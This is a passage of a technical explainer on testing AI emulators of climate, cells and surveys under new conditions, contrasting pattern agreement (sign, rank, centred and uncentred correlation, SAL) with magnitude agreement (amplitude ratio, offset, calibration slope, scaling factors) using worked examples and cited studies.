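# Testing AI predictions under new conditions: pattern agreement and magnitude agreement

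## What a test under new conditions has to show

Researchers use AI models to predict what happens when conditions change, such as how an ocean warms under different sunlight, how a cell behaves after losing one gene, or how people answer a survey after reading a different message. A prediction has pattern agreement if the predicted changes have the right direction, order and shape; for example, the right quantities increase and the largest change occurs in the right place. It has magnitude agreement if the predicted changes are the right size. A model can have one without the other, but its performance is usually summarized with a single error score, which does not show which one is missing.

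An invented example makes the problem visible. Five regions have warmed by known amounts, and two models tried to predict the warming.

| Region | Real change (°C) | Model A (°C) | Model B (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| West | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Centre | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| East | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| South | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Root-mean-square error | – | 0.63 | 0.63 |

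Root-mean-square error is the most common error score for predictions of this sort. It is the square root of the average squared miss, taken here over the five regions. Both models score 0.63 °C, because each model's squared misses add up to 2.00, an average of 0.40 per region.

The two models are useful for different decisions, though. Model A predicts half the real warming in every region, so it has the regions in the right order and proportions. A government with enough money to protect only one region from heat should use Model A, which points to South, the region that warmed most. If it used Model B, it would spend the money on North, which warmed least. But an electricity company that needs to know the total extra cooling for all five regions should use Model B, which gives the correct average of 1.2 °C. Assuming the regions have equal populations, Model A would leave the company with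 about half the cooling it needs. Neither the government nor the company can tell from the number 0.63 which model to use.

A model's score also means little until the model has beaten a sensible baseline, which is a deliberately simple predictor. A forecast of no change would score 1.26, and both models beat that comfortably. A forecast of 1.2 °C everywhere would score 0.40 and beat both models, even though it contains no information about where the warming falls. Nobody could have issued that second forecast in advance, because it takes its average from the answer, but anyone with a decent independent estimate of the average could come close.

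### Scoring the change instead of the outcome

The table lists changes, not temperatures. The temperature that a region ends up with is its state. Its response is the difference between that state and the state under a control condition, in which nothing has changed. Evaluators obtain both the predicted and the real response by subtraction:

response = outcome under the new condition − outcome under the control condition

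Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, measure how an AI model of the ocean responds to changed conditions. They run the model twice from the same starting states, once with the winds, surface heat and sunlight of a pre-industrial climate and once with those of 6,000 years ago, and subtract the pre-industrial run from the other. Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, defines the response the same way but uses averages over many runs. Averaging matters in a chaotic system because any single pair of runs also differs by chance.

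Subtracting the model's own control run removes errors that are the same in both conditions. A model that runs 3 °C too warm before and after the change therefore gets the response exactly right, even though its temperatures are wrong. A model that simulates the original state accurately but gets the response wrong is more dangerous, because its accurate state can be mistaken for success.

Suppose the five regions started at 2, 9, 14, 20 and 27 °C. Adding Model B's predicted changes to those temperatures gives final temperatures that have a correlation of 0.999 with the real ones, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step and −1 means that they move in exactly opposite ways. The correlation between the predicted and real changes alone is −0.25. The first correlation is so high because South started 25 °C warmer than North, and both the predicted and real final temperatures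 include that gap. Predicting a degree of warming in the wrong region barely affects it. Copying the starting temperatures and predicting no change gives an even higher correlation, above 0.9999.

This problem affects root-mean-square error differently. The starting temperatures cancel, so Model B's error is 0.63 °C on either version of the test. That error can seem small if a reader compares it with the 25 °C spread between regions, but it is more than half of the average change the model was supposed to predict, which is 1.2 °C.

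Cell biologists have the same problem with gene expression, the level of activity of each gene in a cell. *A Standardized Framework For Evaluating Gene Expression Generative Models* (2026) explains that when disturbed and undisturbed cells have similar average expression, the many genes that barely react dominate the correlation between predicted and real expression. The correlation is then artificially high, whether or not the model has captured any effect of the disturbance. The framework uses the same remedy, subtracting the average of matched control cells from both the predicted and the real cells before it computes the correlation.

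*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models of the atmosphere, which simulated the weather from the observed sea temperatures of 1979 to 2024. Most of them came closer to the recorded average climate than a conventional physics-based model did, though the comparison favoured them somewhat because they had been trained on that record and the physics-based model had not been tuned to it. The study then raised the sea temperature everywhere by 2 °C and by 4 °C. In physics-based models, such a change warms the land even more than the sea, but in three of the eight AI models the land cooled. No observations exist for a world with uniformly warmer seas, so it is hard to say exactly how much the land should warm, but cooling is implausible enough to be judged an error without that figure.

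### Why a good state does not bring a good response with it

A model that reproduces the state very accurately sometimes also learns what produces the response, but training only weakly encourages this. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* that most step-by-step AI climate models learn by reducing their forecast errors over a few days, while the effect of greenhouse gases is small at any moment and builds up over decades. A model can therefore get that effect badly wrong with almost no increase in its training error.

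The historical record also allows shortcuts. Carbon dioxide has risen steadily for as long as satellites have observed the weather, so a model that receives the carbon dioxide level as an input can use it to look up when particular events happened, such as the large El Niños (periodic warmings of the tropical Pacific). Henn and colleagues left carbon dioxide out of the inputs for that reason. A model with such a lookup would score very well on past states, but the lookup wouldn't help it predict a new one.

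Subel and Zanna tested whether a model's score on the state predicts its score on the response. They saved versions of their ocean model at many points during four training runs, then measured each version's error on the average ocean state and how well its response matched the real pattern. Most versions had state errors between 0.18 and 0.36 °C. A reliable link between low state error and a good response would produce a strongly negative rank correlation between error and response skill in every run. For the Pacific, the correlation was positive in all four runs, ranging from about 0.1 to about 0.9, while the Atlantic values lay between −0.5 and 0.7. Subel and Zanna rightly don't read much into the sign, since successive versions from one training run are not independent samples. But versions with similar state errors differed a great deal in their responses, which weakens the case for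 the common practice of keeping whichever version has the lowest error.

### How new the new condition is

A test is out-of-sample if the model was not trained on the test data. This is the minimum requirement, and the test values may still all lie within the range of the training data. A test is out-of-distribution if the values, or the combinations of values, lie outside what the training data covered.

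Subel and Zanna trained one version of their ocean model on a simulated pre-industrial ocean. In the simulated ocean of 6,000 years ago, at most 0.01% of temperature and salinity values in any region fall outside the pre-industrial range, so that test is out-of-sample but in-distribution. In a simulation where carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, up to 0.7% of values fall outside the range around the time the gas has doubled, and the model had no training examples of those values.

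Such percentages count values one at a time, so they can miss a new combination of familiar values. Beucler and colleagues report a case from ACE2, an AI atmosphere model trained on a historical period in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together. Its developers then ran it with the observed sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. Although each input was familiar on its own, the global air temperature showed an unrealistically weak warming trend, apparently because the model had never had to separate the effect of sea temperature from that of carbon dioxide.

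Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Epoch Like the Present* that out-of-distribution conditions are the normal case for climate. They divided the atmospheric record of 1979 to 2025 into five periods, compared each later period with the first, and found that the statistical evidence for a shift was stronger the further a period was from the starting decade. They also criticize much of the work on AI climate models for including no out-of-distribution test. Their argument still leaves room for hope, because the laws of physics stay the same in a warmer world and only the inputs change. A model that had learned those laws would keep working, whereas a model that predicts human behaviour has no such guarantee.

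### What the prediction is compared with

Many of the models in these tests are emulators, which are AI models trained to reproduce the behaviour of a slower simulation or a record of observations. Their appeal is speed; ACE2, for example, runs about 130 times faster than the simulation it imitates, according to Beucler and colleagues. An emulator of a simulation is also easy to test, because researchers can run the original simulation under the new condition and check whether the emulator's output matches. The output they score it against is called the reference data.

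A test shows only how well a model matches its reference. If the reference simulation warms too little, an emulator that reproduces it accurately will also warm too little and still score perfectly. Beucler and colleagues note more generally that tests against held-out simulations can show that an emulator is faithful to its parent model, but not that it is faithful to the Earth. Observational records have limits too. The eight atmosphere models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that blends measurements with a forecasting model, and Henn and colleagues acknowledge that observations only poorly constrain its rainfall and some of its long-term trends. When a model disagrees with such a record about the size of a trend, the error may be in either one.

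Testing a model's predicted response also requires different baselines. Weather forecasters traditionally compare a model with persistence (tomorrow will be like today) or climatology (this July will be like the average July). Subel and Zanna point out that both predict a response of exactly zero, which makes them very easy to beat. Subel and Zanna used two harder baselines, which estimate the ocean state from the wind and heat at the surface without using the ocean's earlier state. If such a baseline produces the same pattern as the emulator, the pattern alone is not evidence that the emulator has learned how the ocean works.

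### The question behind the tests

The best-known statement of the distinction between pattern and magnitude predates these AI models. In *Evaluation of climate models using palaeoclimatic data*, Braconnot, Harrison and colleagues (2012) found that conventional climate models reproduce the direction and large-scale patterns of past climate changes but tend to underestimate the size of regional changes. They did not determine whether the models respond too weakly to external forcing, have too little internal variability, or represent an important feedback poorly or omit it.

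The same finding raises three questions about an AI model. What does agreement in pattern prove, if a simple baseline can sometimes produce the pattern too? What does agreement in magnitude prove, if Model B can get the average warming exactly right but put the warming in the wrong places? Does either kind of agreement carry over to conditions where nobody can check the predictions?

Most users care about the last part, but it has no definitive answer for any kind of model. Beucler and colleagues note that physics-based models, too, cannot be checked against climates that have not happened, and they call good performance on the historical record necessary but insufficient. Subel and Zanna think that where the truth is unavailable, evaluators have to show that a model remains physically consistent outside its training data.

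Falasca proposes a more mathematical approach. There are infinitely many ways to disturb a system, so no one can test them all directly. But if the response is close to linear, meaning that doubling a push doubles the response and the effects of separate pushes add up, a finite set of tests is enough. Each test measures how the model responds to a brief, small push on one variable, and these responses can be scaled and added to predict the response to any other small disturbance. This works only while the disturbance is small enough for the linear approximation to hold, and many of the changes people most want predicted may well be too large.

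## Pattern agreement: direction, order and shape

A predicted response can be right in direction (what increases and what decreases), in order (what changes most) and in shape (how large the changes are relative to each other). A model can get one of these right and the others wrong. Evaluators commonly use four measures to check them. In the formulas, n is the number of items (such as places, genes or survey questions), and pᵢ and rᵢ are the predicted and reference responses of item i.

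### Four measures and what each one misses

The least demanding measure is sign agreement, the share of items that the model moves in the right direction:

sign agreement = (number of items where pᵢ and rᵢ have the same sign) / n

The percentage of changes predicted in the right direction ignores their size and order. It can also be high without much skill if most of the real changes go the same way. All five regions in the invented example warmed, so Models A and B both score 100%, but predicting "warmer" for every region would score the same. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather scientists, warns in its online guide that the most common category dominates any score of this type. The guide's made-up year of rain forecasts is right on 83% of days. Random forecasts with the same number of rainy days would be right on about 57%, so the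 forecasts achieve 0.61 of the possible improvement over chance. That correction doesn't help when every real change has the same sign. Such a test can still identify a model that gets the direction wrong, like the AI atmosphere models in which the land cooled, but passing it is weak evidence of skill.

Rank correlation measures order. Evaluators number the items from smallest to largest change, once for the prediction and once for the reference, and compare the two numberings. If no two items tie, and dᵢ is the difference between item i's two ranks, then

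rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

The result is 1 for the same order and −1 for the opposite order. It doesn't change if you add a constant to every prediction, double them all or greatly exaggerate the largest one. That suits someone who only has to decide which regions to protect first. But the formula counts a swap between two nearly equal items as heavily as a swap between two very different ones. If thousands of genes barely react, their order is mostly noise, and it can outweigh the order of the few that react strongly.

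Centred pattern correlation measures shape. It subtracts the average from each set of responses and then checks whether the remaining highs and lows coincide:

centred correlation = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

Here p̄ and r̄ are the averages and wᵢ is the weight of item i, with all weights adding up to 1. The 2001 report of the IPCC's *Working Group I*, which assesses the physical science for the UN climate panel, explains that researchers used pattern correlations partly because errors in the amplitude of a response don't affect them. If the correlation is centred, errors in the global average don't affect it either. This helps researchers find out whether greenhouse gases or something else caused a change when the expected strength of the effect is uncertain, but it is much less useful to someone who has to prepare for the change.

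Uncentred pattern correlation, also called cosine similarity, leaves the averages in:

uncentred correlation = Σ wᵢpᵢrᵢ / √[Σ wᵢpᵢ² × Σ wᵢrᵢ²]

It equals 1 only if the prediction is the reference multiplied by some positive number, in which case the signs, the order and the shape are all correct. A perfect score is therefore more demanding than on any of the other measures. A merely high score can be very undemanding, because the top of the fraction is the sum of two parts:

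Σ wᵢpᵢrᵢ = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)(rᵢ − r̄) + p̄r̄

For Model B, the first part is −0.04 and the second is 1.44. The model predicts warming in the wrong places but still gets an uncentred correlation of 0.88, because both averages are large and positive. Santer, Wigley and Jones (1993), in *Correlation methods in fingerprint detection studies*, found the same effect in real data when they searched temperature records for the warming patterns that five climate models predicted. The average dominated their uncentred statistic so much that using it was equivalent to using the average temperature.

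For genes or survey questions, every weight is usually 1/n. Maps need unequal weights because grid cells measured in degrees of latitude and longitude get narrower towards the poles. A one-degree grid has as many cells between 80° and 90° north as between the equator and 10° north, but the polar band covers only about one eleventh as much area. The documentation of NCL, a programming language for climate data, shows how to weight each cell by the cosine of its latitude, which is 1 at the equator and 0.5 at 60°. Sign agreement on a map needs the same weights, because otherwise the Arctic could account for most of a model's score.

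The following table applies all four measures to some small examples, with equal weights.

| Prediction | Real change | Sign agreement | Rank correlation | Centred correlation | Uncentred correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | five regions | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | five regions | 100% | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 °C everywhere | five regions | 100% | undefined | undefined | 0.95 |
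| −3, −2, −1 | +1, +2, +3 | 0% | 1 | 1 | −0.71 |
| +10, −1, −1, −1 | +10, +1, +1, +1 | 25% | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |

In the fourth row, three quantities rose by 1, 2 and 3, and the model predicted that they would fall by 3, 2 and 1. Every predicted sign is wrong, but the order and spacing are correct because each prediction is exactly 4 too low. Centring removes this constant error, so the centred correlation is 1.

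The uncentred correlation exposes this failure but misses others. In the third row, a forecast of the same warming everywhere scores 0.95, whether it predicts a tenth of a degree or ten degrees. In the fifth row, one very large change that the model predicted correctly keeps both correlations high even though three signs are wrong. Evaluators therefore have to check direction and shape separately, using sign agreement for direction and centred correlation for shape.

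Climate researchers have disagreed about which correlation to prefer. Santer and colleagues considered the centred version the most informative for detecting a warming signal. The IPCC report describes an argument that the uncentred version instead suits detection, because it includes the average response, while the centred version suits attribution to a cause, because it compares the patterns more cleanly. NCL's documentation warns against using the centred version for attribution at all, but the IPCC sentence it quotes says only that centred correlations "alone are not sufficient". *Correlation approaches to detection* (Wigley, Santer and Taylor, 2000), a reply to critics of these methods, argued that researchers should consider both the similarity of the patterns and the average. Considering both is also sensible when testing an AI model.

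### When a high score means little

Permanent differences between places, which raised the correlation of Model B's final temperatures to 0.999, can make even random forecasts look skilful. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands where weather forecasting is impossible. One island is warmer on average than the other, and each day's forecast is a random draw from that island's usual weather. The forecasts have no skill on either island alone. But when Hamill and Juras pooled 40,000 days from each island, three standard scores indicated skill, and this apparent skill grew as the difference between the islands' average temperatures increased.

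The pooled forecasts would also correlate highly with the outcomes. If day-to-day temperatures on each island have a standard deviation of 1 and the island averages are +2 and −2, the pooled correlation between forecast and outcome is 0.8. With averages of +3 and −3, it is 0.9. Scoring responses removes these permanent differences between islands, but it does not remove a response that every new condition triggers. Such shared responses are a particular difficulty in gene experiments.

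Pooling responses from different regions can also hide where a model fails. Subel and Zanna report a correlation of 0.44 between their ocean model's temperature response and the reference across the whole Pacific. The correlation was 0.64 within 20° of the equator, but only 0.24 between 20° and 65° north. The Pacific figure therefore overstates the agreement in the northern band, which includes the waters off Japan and California.

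A map also contains much less information than its number of points suggests. If one grid cell warms more than expected, its neighbours usually do too, so a model that gets one of them right by luck gets them all right. The effective sample size, as *Efficient design of geographically-defined clusters with spatial autocorrelation* (2020) defines it, is the number of unrelated observations that would give the same precision. Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999), in *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field*, explain how to estimate it for a map that varies over time. They split the variation into separate patterns that are uncorrelated with each other and calculate the share fₖ of the total variance that belongs to each pattern k. Then

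effective number = 1 / Σ fₖ²

The effective number is 1 if a single pattern accounts for all the variance, however many points the map has, and n if n patterns share the variance equally. Bretherton and colleagues applied the method to 48 winters of air-pressure patterns over the Northern Hemisphere, recorded at 672 grid points. The ten largest patterns held about 68% of the variance, so by the formula the effective number is at most about 22.

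The number of independent points strongly affects how large a correlation must be to be convincing. With 672 independent points, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.08 less than 5% of the time. With 22, the threshold rises to about 0.42, so a correlation of 0.3 would be far above the first threshold but below the second. Estimating the number of effective patterns requires a long record. If the record has only as many independent dates as the map has effective patterns, the formula gives about half the true number.

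Block resampling avoids the need to estimate the effective number of independent points. Evaluators divide the map into blocks wider than the distance over which neighbouring values resemble each other, keeping each block's predicted and real values together. They then draw blocks at random, allowing repeats, until they have as many as they started with, and recalculate the correlation. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the original correlation is. Resampling single points instead of blocks would make the correlation look far more certain than it is. The method works poorly if the map fits only a handful of blocks.

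A related method shows how high a correlation chance alone can produce. *Intrinsic timescale develops hierarchically from sensorimotor to association cortex in youth*, a study of brain maps, compares one map with 10,000 randomly rotated copies of another. Rotation puts every feature in the wrong place but keeps neighbours together, so the copies are as smooth as the original. *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data* (2024) instead generates random data with the same similarity between neighbours, and also works for rank correlation. In its opening example, two data sets have a correlation of 0.493. A standard test puts the probability of such a result by chance at less than 2 in a million, which is too low because the test treats neighbouring points as independent. A correlation that passes a test accounting for this dependence is unlikely to be due to chance, but a simple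 baseline may still match it.

Noise can also make a worse model score higher on sign agreement than a better one. Suppose that only 20 of 100 places have a real change large enough to distinguish from natural variability. The better model gets the sign right in all 20 and, by chance, in half of the other 80, so it scores 60%. The worse model gets only 5 of the 20 right but matches 60 of the other 80 by chance, so it scores 65%. This many chance matches can easily occur when large groups of neighbouring places share the same noise.

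The remedy is to count signs only where the real change is clear, or to give those places more weight. Subel and Zanna identify such places with a significance test. They estimate natural variability by splitting each reference simulation into ten 25-year pieces, then mark on their maps where the difference between the two climates is not significant at the 95% level.

If evaluators leave out the marked places, a model could predict a large change where nothing happened without lowering its score. Evaluators should therefore also report the size of the predicted changes in those places. Santer and colleagues showed that weighting both maps by dividing them, point by point, by the local noise makes them look alike before the patterns are compared. If both maps contain some general warming, dividing by the same noise map makes both large where the noise is small. Putting the weights into the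 centred formula avoids this, because the formula then subtracts the weighted averages before comparing the patterns.

### Features in the wrong place

All four measures compare predicted and observed values only at the same place, so a model scores badly if it predicts the right thing slightly out of position. Suppose ten towns lie in a row, and a storm drops 10 mm of rain on the fourth. A model predicts exactly that storm over the fifth town. Its squared errors add up to 200, because it missed the rain in one town and predicted rain that never fell in another. A forecast of no rain anywhere makes only the first mistake and gets a better score of 100. The centred correlation of the displaced storm is −0.11, slightly below the zero that indicates no correlation.

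*SwAIther-Precip* (2026), which describes a method for adding local detail to AI rain forecasts over Switzerland, calls this the "double penalty". The Joint Working Group points out that the penalty can be a poor guide to usefulness. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots would score badly on most standard measures, yet could be very valuable to someone writing a public forecast.

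The same displacement lowers the correlation more for a narrow feature than for a broad one. Subel and Zanna compared how El Niño events change the upper ocean's temperature in the two climates, and their model placed the centre of the positive differences at 172°E instead of 161°E. That is about 1,200 km too far east, but the pattern is so broad that the correlation was still 0.89. A predicted thunderstorm displaced by a fraction of that distance would not overlap the real one. A low correlation for small features may therefore mean that the model has misplaced them or that it has not produced them, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

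One solution is to compare neighbourhoods instead of points. The fractions skill score, which *SwAIther-Precip* uses, compares the predicted and observed shares of places in each neighbourhood where rain exceeds a threshold. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For the storm over the wrong town, the score is 0 when towns are compared one by one, 0.67 with neighbourhoods of three towns and 0.80 with five. Repeating the calculation with larger neighbourhoods shows the scale at which the forecast becomes trustworthy.

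Wernli, Paulat and colleagues (2008), in *SAL*, took a different approach and scored structure, amplitude and location separately. All three components are 0 for a perfect forecast. Amplitude compares the average rainfall over the whole area, R, in the forecast (F) and the observations (O):

A = (R_F − R_O) / [0.5 × (R_F + R_O)]

A positive value means the prediction has too much rain in total, and a negative value means it has too little. Predicting twice the real amount gives a value of 0.67. The value doesn't depend on where the rain falls.

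For the other two components, evaluators first identify rain objects, which are connected areas where the rain exceeds a threshold. They don't have to decide which predicted object corresponds to which real one. To score structure, they divide the total rain in each object by its peak value, average the results over all objects with more weight on the wetter ones, and call the average V:

S = (V_F − V_O) / [0.5 × (V_F + V_O)]

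A broad, flat area of drizzle has a high V, and a sharp downpour has a low V. S is therefore positive if the predicted objects are too large or too flat, and negative if they are too small or too peaked.

The location score is the sum of two parts. The first is the distance between the centres of mass of the predicted and real rain, relative to the size of the area. The second compares how far the rain objects lie, on average, from their centre of mass in the prediction and in reality. Without the second part, a prediction of one storm in the middle of the map would count as correctly located even if there were two storms at opposite edges. The storm over the wrong town gets 0 for structure, 0 for amplitude and 0.11 for location, because it is one step out of place in a row nine steps long. These scores describe the error far better than a correlation of −0.11, because they show that only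 the location was wrong.

Wernli and colleagues tried the method on four years of daily rain forecasts for a German river catchment. A detailed regional model had a typical structure score close to zero, while a coarser global model's score was strongly positive, so its rain areas were too large or too flat. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026) presents an AI weather model that covers Switzerland at 1 km resolution. With the same method, the model's amplitude score was near zero in both summer and winter, so it produced about the right amount of rain, but it did not reproduce the rain's spatial structure. The structure scores for the two seasons barely overlapped, and a whole-year average would have obscured the difference.

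SAL's location score can be perfect even when the model has rotated the rain pattern around its centre. The results also depend on how evaluators define an object. *Using the SAL technique for spatial verification of cloud processes* (2016) examines how sensitive the results are to the threshold, the amount of smoothing and the minimum object size. Evaluators should fix these settings before they see the scores. SAL also assumes quantities that cannot be negative, such as rainfall. A response usually contains both increases and decreases, which can cancel in the averages and make the amplitude formula meaningless, so evaluators have to score the increases and decreases as separate maps.

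## Magnitude agreement: size, offset and rescaling

Unlike SAL's amplitude score, four other measures of size still work when some changes are positive and others negative. They can give conflicting results for the same prediction because each compares a different feature of the predicted and real responses.

### Four measures of size

The formulas use the same symbols as before. They give every item equal weight, but maps again need area weights.

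The amplitude ratio compares how much the responses vary from item to item:

amplitude ratio = √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² / Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

A ratio of 0.5 means that the predicted differences between places are half as large as the real ones. AI models trained by squared error tend to have ratios below 1, because squared error counts a misplaced feature twice, once where it was predicted and once where it occurred. AI predictions of survey experiments tend to exaggerate the effects.

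The mean offset compares the averages:

mean offset = p̄ − r̄

The calibration slope is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the reference responses from the predicted ones:

calibration slope = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

If the slope is 1, regions predicted to warm 1 °C more than others did warm 1 °C more, on average. A slope below 1 means that the predicted differences are too large, and a slope above 1 means that they are too small.

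The peak ratio compares only the largest changes, wherever they occur:

peak ratio = largest |pᵢ| / largest |rᵢ|

It suits an engineer who has to design for the worst case.

The following table applies all four to the invented example of five regions, where the real changes from North to South were 0.6, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 °C. Models A and B are the same as before, and C and D are new.

| Model | Predicted changes (°C) | Amplitude ratio | Mean offset (°C) | Calibration slope | Peak ratio |
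|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.50 | −0.6 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.8, 1.0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.0 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.5, 1.4, 1.0, 1.3, 1.8 | 0.65 | +0.2 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| D | 1.6, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.8 | 1.00 | +1.0 | 1.00 | 1.56 |

Model D predicts exactly 1 °C too much warming everywhere. Its amplitude ratio and calibration slope are still perfect, because both formulas subtract the averages first. An evaluator who reported only the amplitude ratio would miss an error almost as large as the average real change.

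Model C predicts the largest change correctly and in the right region, but its amplitude ratio is only 0.65. This is because the amplitude ratio depends on all five regions, while the peak ratio depends on only one, and the model's predictions for the other four are too similar to each other. Subel and Zanna also warn that the amplitude ratio for their ocean model can fall below 1 even where the model reproduces the peaks well.

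The amplitude ratio and the calibration slope of Model C seem to contradict each other. According to the first, the predicted differences between regions are too small, and according to the second they are too large. The following identity explains how both can be true:

calibration slope = centred correlation / amplitude ratio

Model C's centred correlation is only 0.31, so most of the variation it predicts is in the wrong places. For example, it predicts 0.5 °C more warming in North than in Centre, but North warmed 0.6 °C less. The differences it predicts between regions are too small overall, yet a user should still reduce them by more than half. Model B is a more extreme case, because three of its four measures are perfect and only the calibration slope shows that the warming is in the wrong regions. Evaluators should therefore always report a correlation alongside an amplitude ratio.

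### Noise in the reference data

Reference data usually contain noise, from imperfect instruments or from natural variability that has nothing to do with the new condition. If the noise is unrelated to the real response, it adds to the spread:

variance of recorded response = variance of real response + variance of noise

Even a perfect prediction then gets an amplitude ratio below 1, because it contains the real response without the noise. The real changes in the five regions have a variance of 0.16. If noise adds another 0.04, a perfect prediction scores √(0.16/0.20), or 0.89. If the noise has as much variance as the real changes, it scores 0.71. An evaluator who doesn't know about the noise would conclude that the model underestimates the size of the changes.

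The correction is simple if the variance of the noise is known:

corrected amplitude ratio = SD of prediction / √(variance of recorded response − variance of noise)

In the example, this gives 0.4/√(0.20 − 0.04), which is 1. Evaluators can estimate the noise from repeated measurements of the same response. Because a response is the difference between two conditions, their noise variances add. The correction becomes unstable if noise accounts for most of the recorded variance. If noise seems to account for all of it, evaluators cannot tell from the data whether the predicted amplitude is right.

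Noise in the reference measurements makes the mean offset less certain but doesn't bias it, unless all the measurements share an error, such as one from a badly adjusted instrument. The calibration slope also stays correct on average, because the noise is unrelated to the predictions. Regressing the prediction on the reference would give a slope that shrinks as the reference gets noisier, which is a good reason to regress the reference on the prediction instead.

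Noise distorts the peak ratio most, because the largest recorded change is likely to be one that noise has exaggerated. Suppose 100 places all really changed by 1 °C and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. The largest recorded change will be about 1.5 °C on average, so a perfect prediction gets a peak ratio of about 0.67. Subtracting a variance doesn't correct this. A better method is to use half of the record to choose the places with the largest changes and the other half to measure those changes.

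Noise in the predictions raises the amplitude ratio and lowers the calibration slope, because some of the predicted differences are random. Evaluators can reduce this noise by averaging several runs. In Subel and Zanna's study, the noise was negligible. Five runs of the ocean model under the same repeating yearly cycle of winds and heat differed by at most 0.000006 °C, while the reference simulation's response varied by up to 0.045 °C from one 25-year piece to another.

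In that study, the low amplitude ratios must come mostly from the models, not from noise in the reference. Subel and Zanna trained one model on the pre-industrial ocean and another on the ocean of 6,000 years ago, then ran both models in both climates. Each model predicted how the seasonal temperature range in the upper Pacific differs between the climates, and the amplitude ratios were 0.66 and 0.72. Noise would have to make up 56% of the reference's variance for a perfect prediction to score 0.66. Noise would also have lowered the ratio when Subel and Zanna calculated the difference using each model only for the climate it was trained on, but that ratio was 1.03 against the same reference.

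### When one multiplier is enough

If a model's responses are too weak, a user may be tempted to multiply them all by the same number. This cannot repair the pattern, because a positive multiplier leaves every sign, rank and correlation unchanged. The multiplier that makes the squared error as small as possible is

k = Σ pᵢrᵢ / Σ pᵢ²

The multiplier that minimizes the root-mean-square error is 2 for Model A, and it makes the predictions perfect. For Model C it is 0.84, which reduces the error only from 0.45 to 0.39 °C. Multiplying Model C's predictions by 1.53 would bring its amplitude ratio to 1 but raise the error to 1.06 °C. Model D needs a subtraction, which no multiplier can replace.

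A multiplier is a valid correction only if the model's predictions are too weak by about the same proportion for every item. Evaluators can check this by fitting k separately to different groups of items, such as tropical and polar regions, or small and large responses. If the values of k differ by more than noise can explain, a single multiplier will improve the predictions for some groups and worsen them for others.

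The deficit also has to be stable across conditions. A model might produce half the real response to a small push and three quarters of it to a large one. A multiplier of 2 would then correct the first response but make the second 50% too large. Detecting this requires at least two new conditions.

The last requirement is that evaluators estimate the multiplier on one dataset and confirm it on another. The best k can never increase the squared error on the data used to estimate it, since k = 1 was one of the options, so an improvement on those data doesn't show that the multiplier works. If users want to apply the multiplier to a new climate or hospital, the confirming data should come from a climate or hospital that wasn't used in the estimate.

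### Scaling factors in climate attribution

Climate scientists have long used multipliers to connect simulations with observations. Klaus Hasselmann laid the foundations of the method, called optimal fingerprinting, from 1979 onwards. Researchers first simulate the pattern of change that each possible cause would produce and then estimate how strongly each pattern appears in the observations:

observed change = β₁ × simulated response to cause 1 + β₂ × simulated response to cause 2 + residual

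Each β is a scaling factor. If β is 1, the simulated response has the right size, and if it is 2, the real response is twice as strong as the simulated one. Researchers say they have detected a cause if the uncertainty range of its β excludes zero. If the range also includes 1, the simulated size is compatible with the observations. With one cause, β is essentially a calibration slope. The fit is called "optimal" because it gives more weight to features that natural variability disturbs less.

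If multiplying was enough, the residual should look like natural variability, whose size researchers estimate from simulations in which no cause is acting. To test this, they express the residual as K unrelated components, divide the square of each by the variance expected from natural variability, and add up the results. If the patterns are right and the fit used m scaling factors, the sum should be about K − m. A much larger sum means that the simulated patterns have the wrong shape or that the simulations contain too little natural variability. The test has little power when natural variability is large, because the variability can hide a considerable error in the pattern.

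Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, detected the influence of greenhouse gases with high confidence, but the combined influence of sulphate pollution and ozone loss was less clear. From the size of the observed signal, they inferred a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) of 1.2 to 3.4 °C, assuming that the model responds at the right speed and that there are no non-linear feedbacks. They warned that the upper limit could be up to 25% too low because of uncertainty in the simulated patterns.

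Those assumptions correspond closely to the conditions for using a multiplier. An error in the pattern means the deficit isn't uniform. If the model responds at the wrong speed, or if feedbacks strengthen as the planet warms, a factor estimated from past warming won't be right for future warming. The residual test checks for an error in the pattern but not for a change in the factor, because it uses the same record as the estimate. Only later observations can confirm that the factor has stayed the same.

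The simulated patterns also contain noise, which pulls ordinary estimates of β towards zero. If the noise in a single run has the same variance as the real signal, a true β of 1 is estimated as about 0.5 from one run, 0.8 from the average of four runs and 0.91 from the average of ten. Researchers can correct for this with total least squares, a form of regression that allows for noise on both sides of the equation. The problem is easier to avoid with AI emulators, because each run takes little computing power and researchers can average many of them.

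### Forces between atoms

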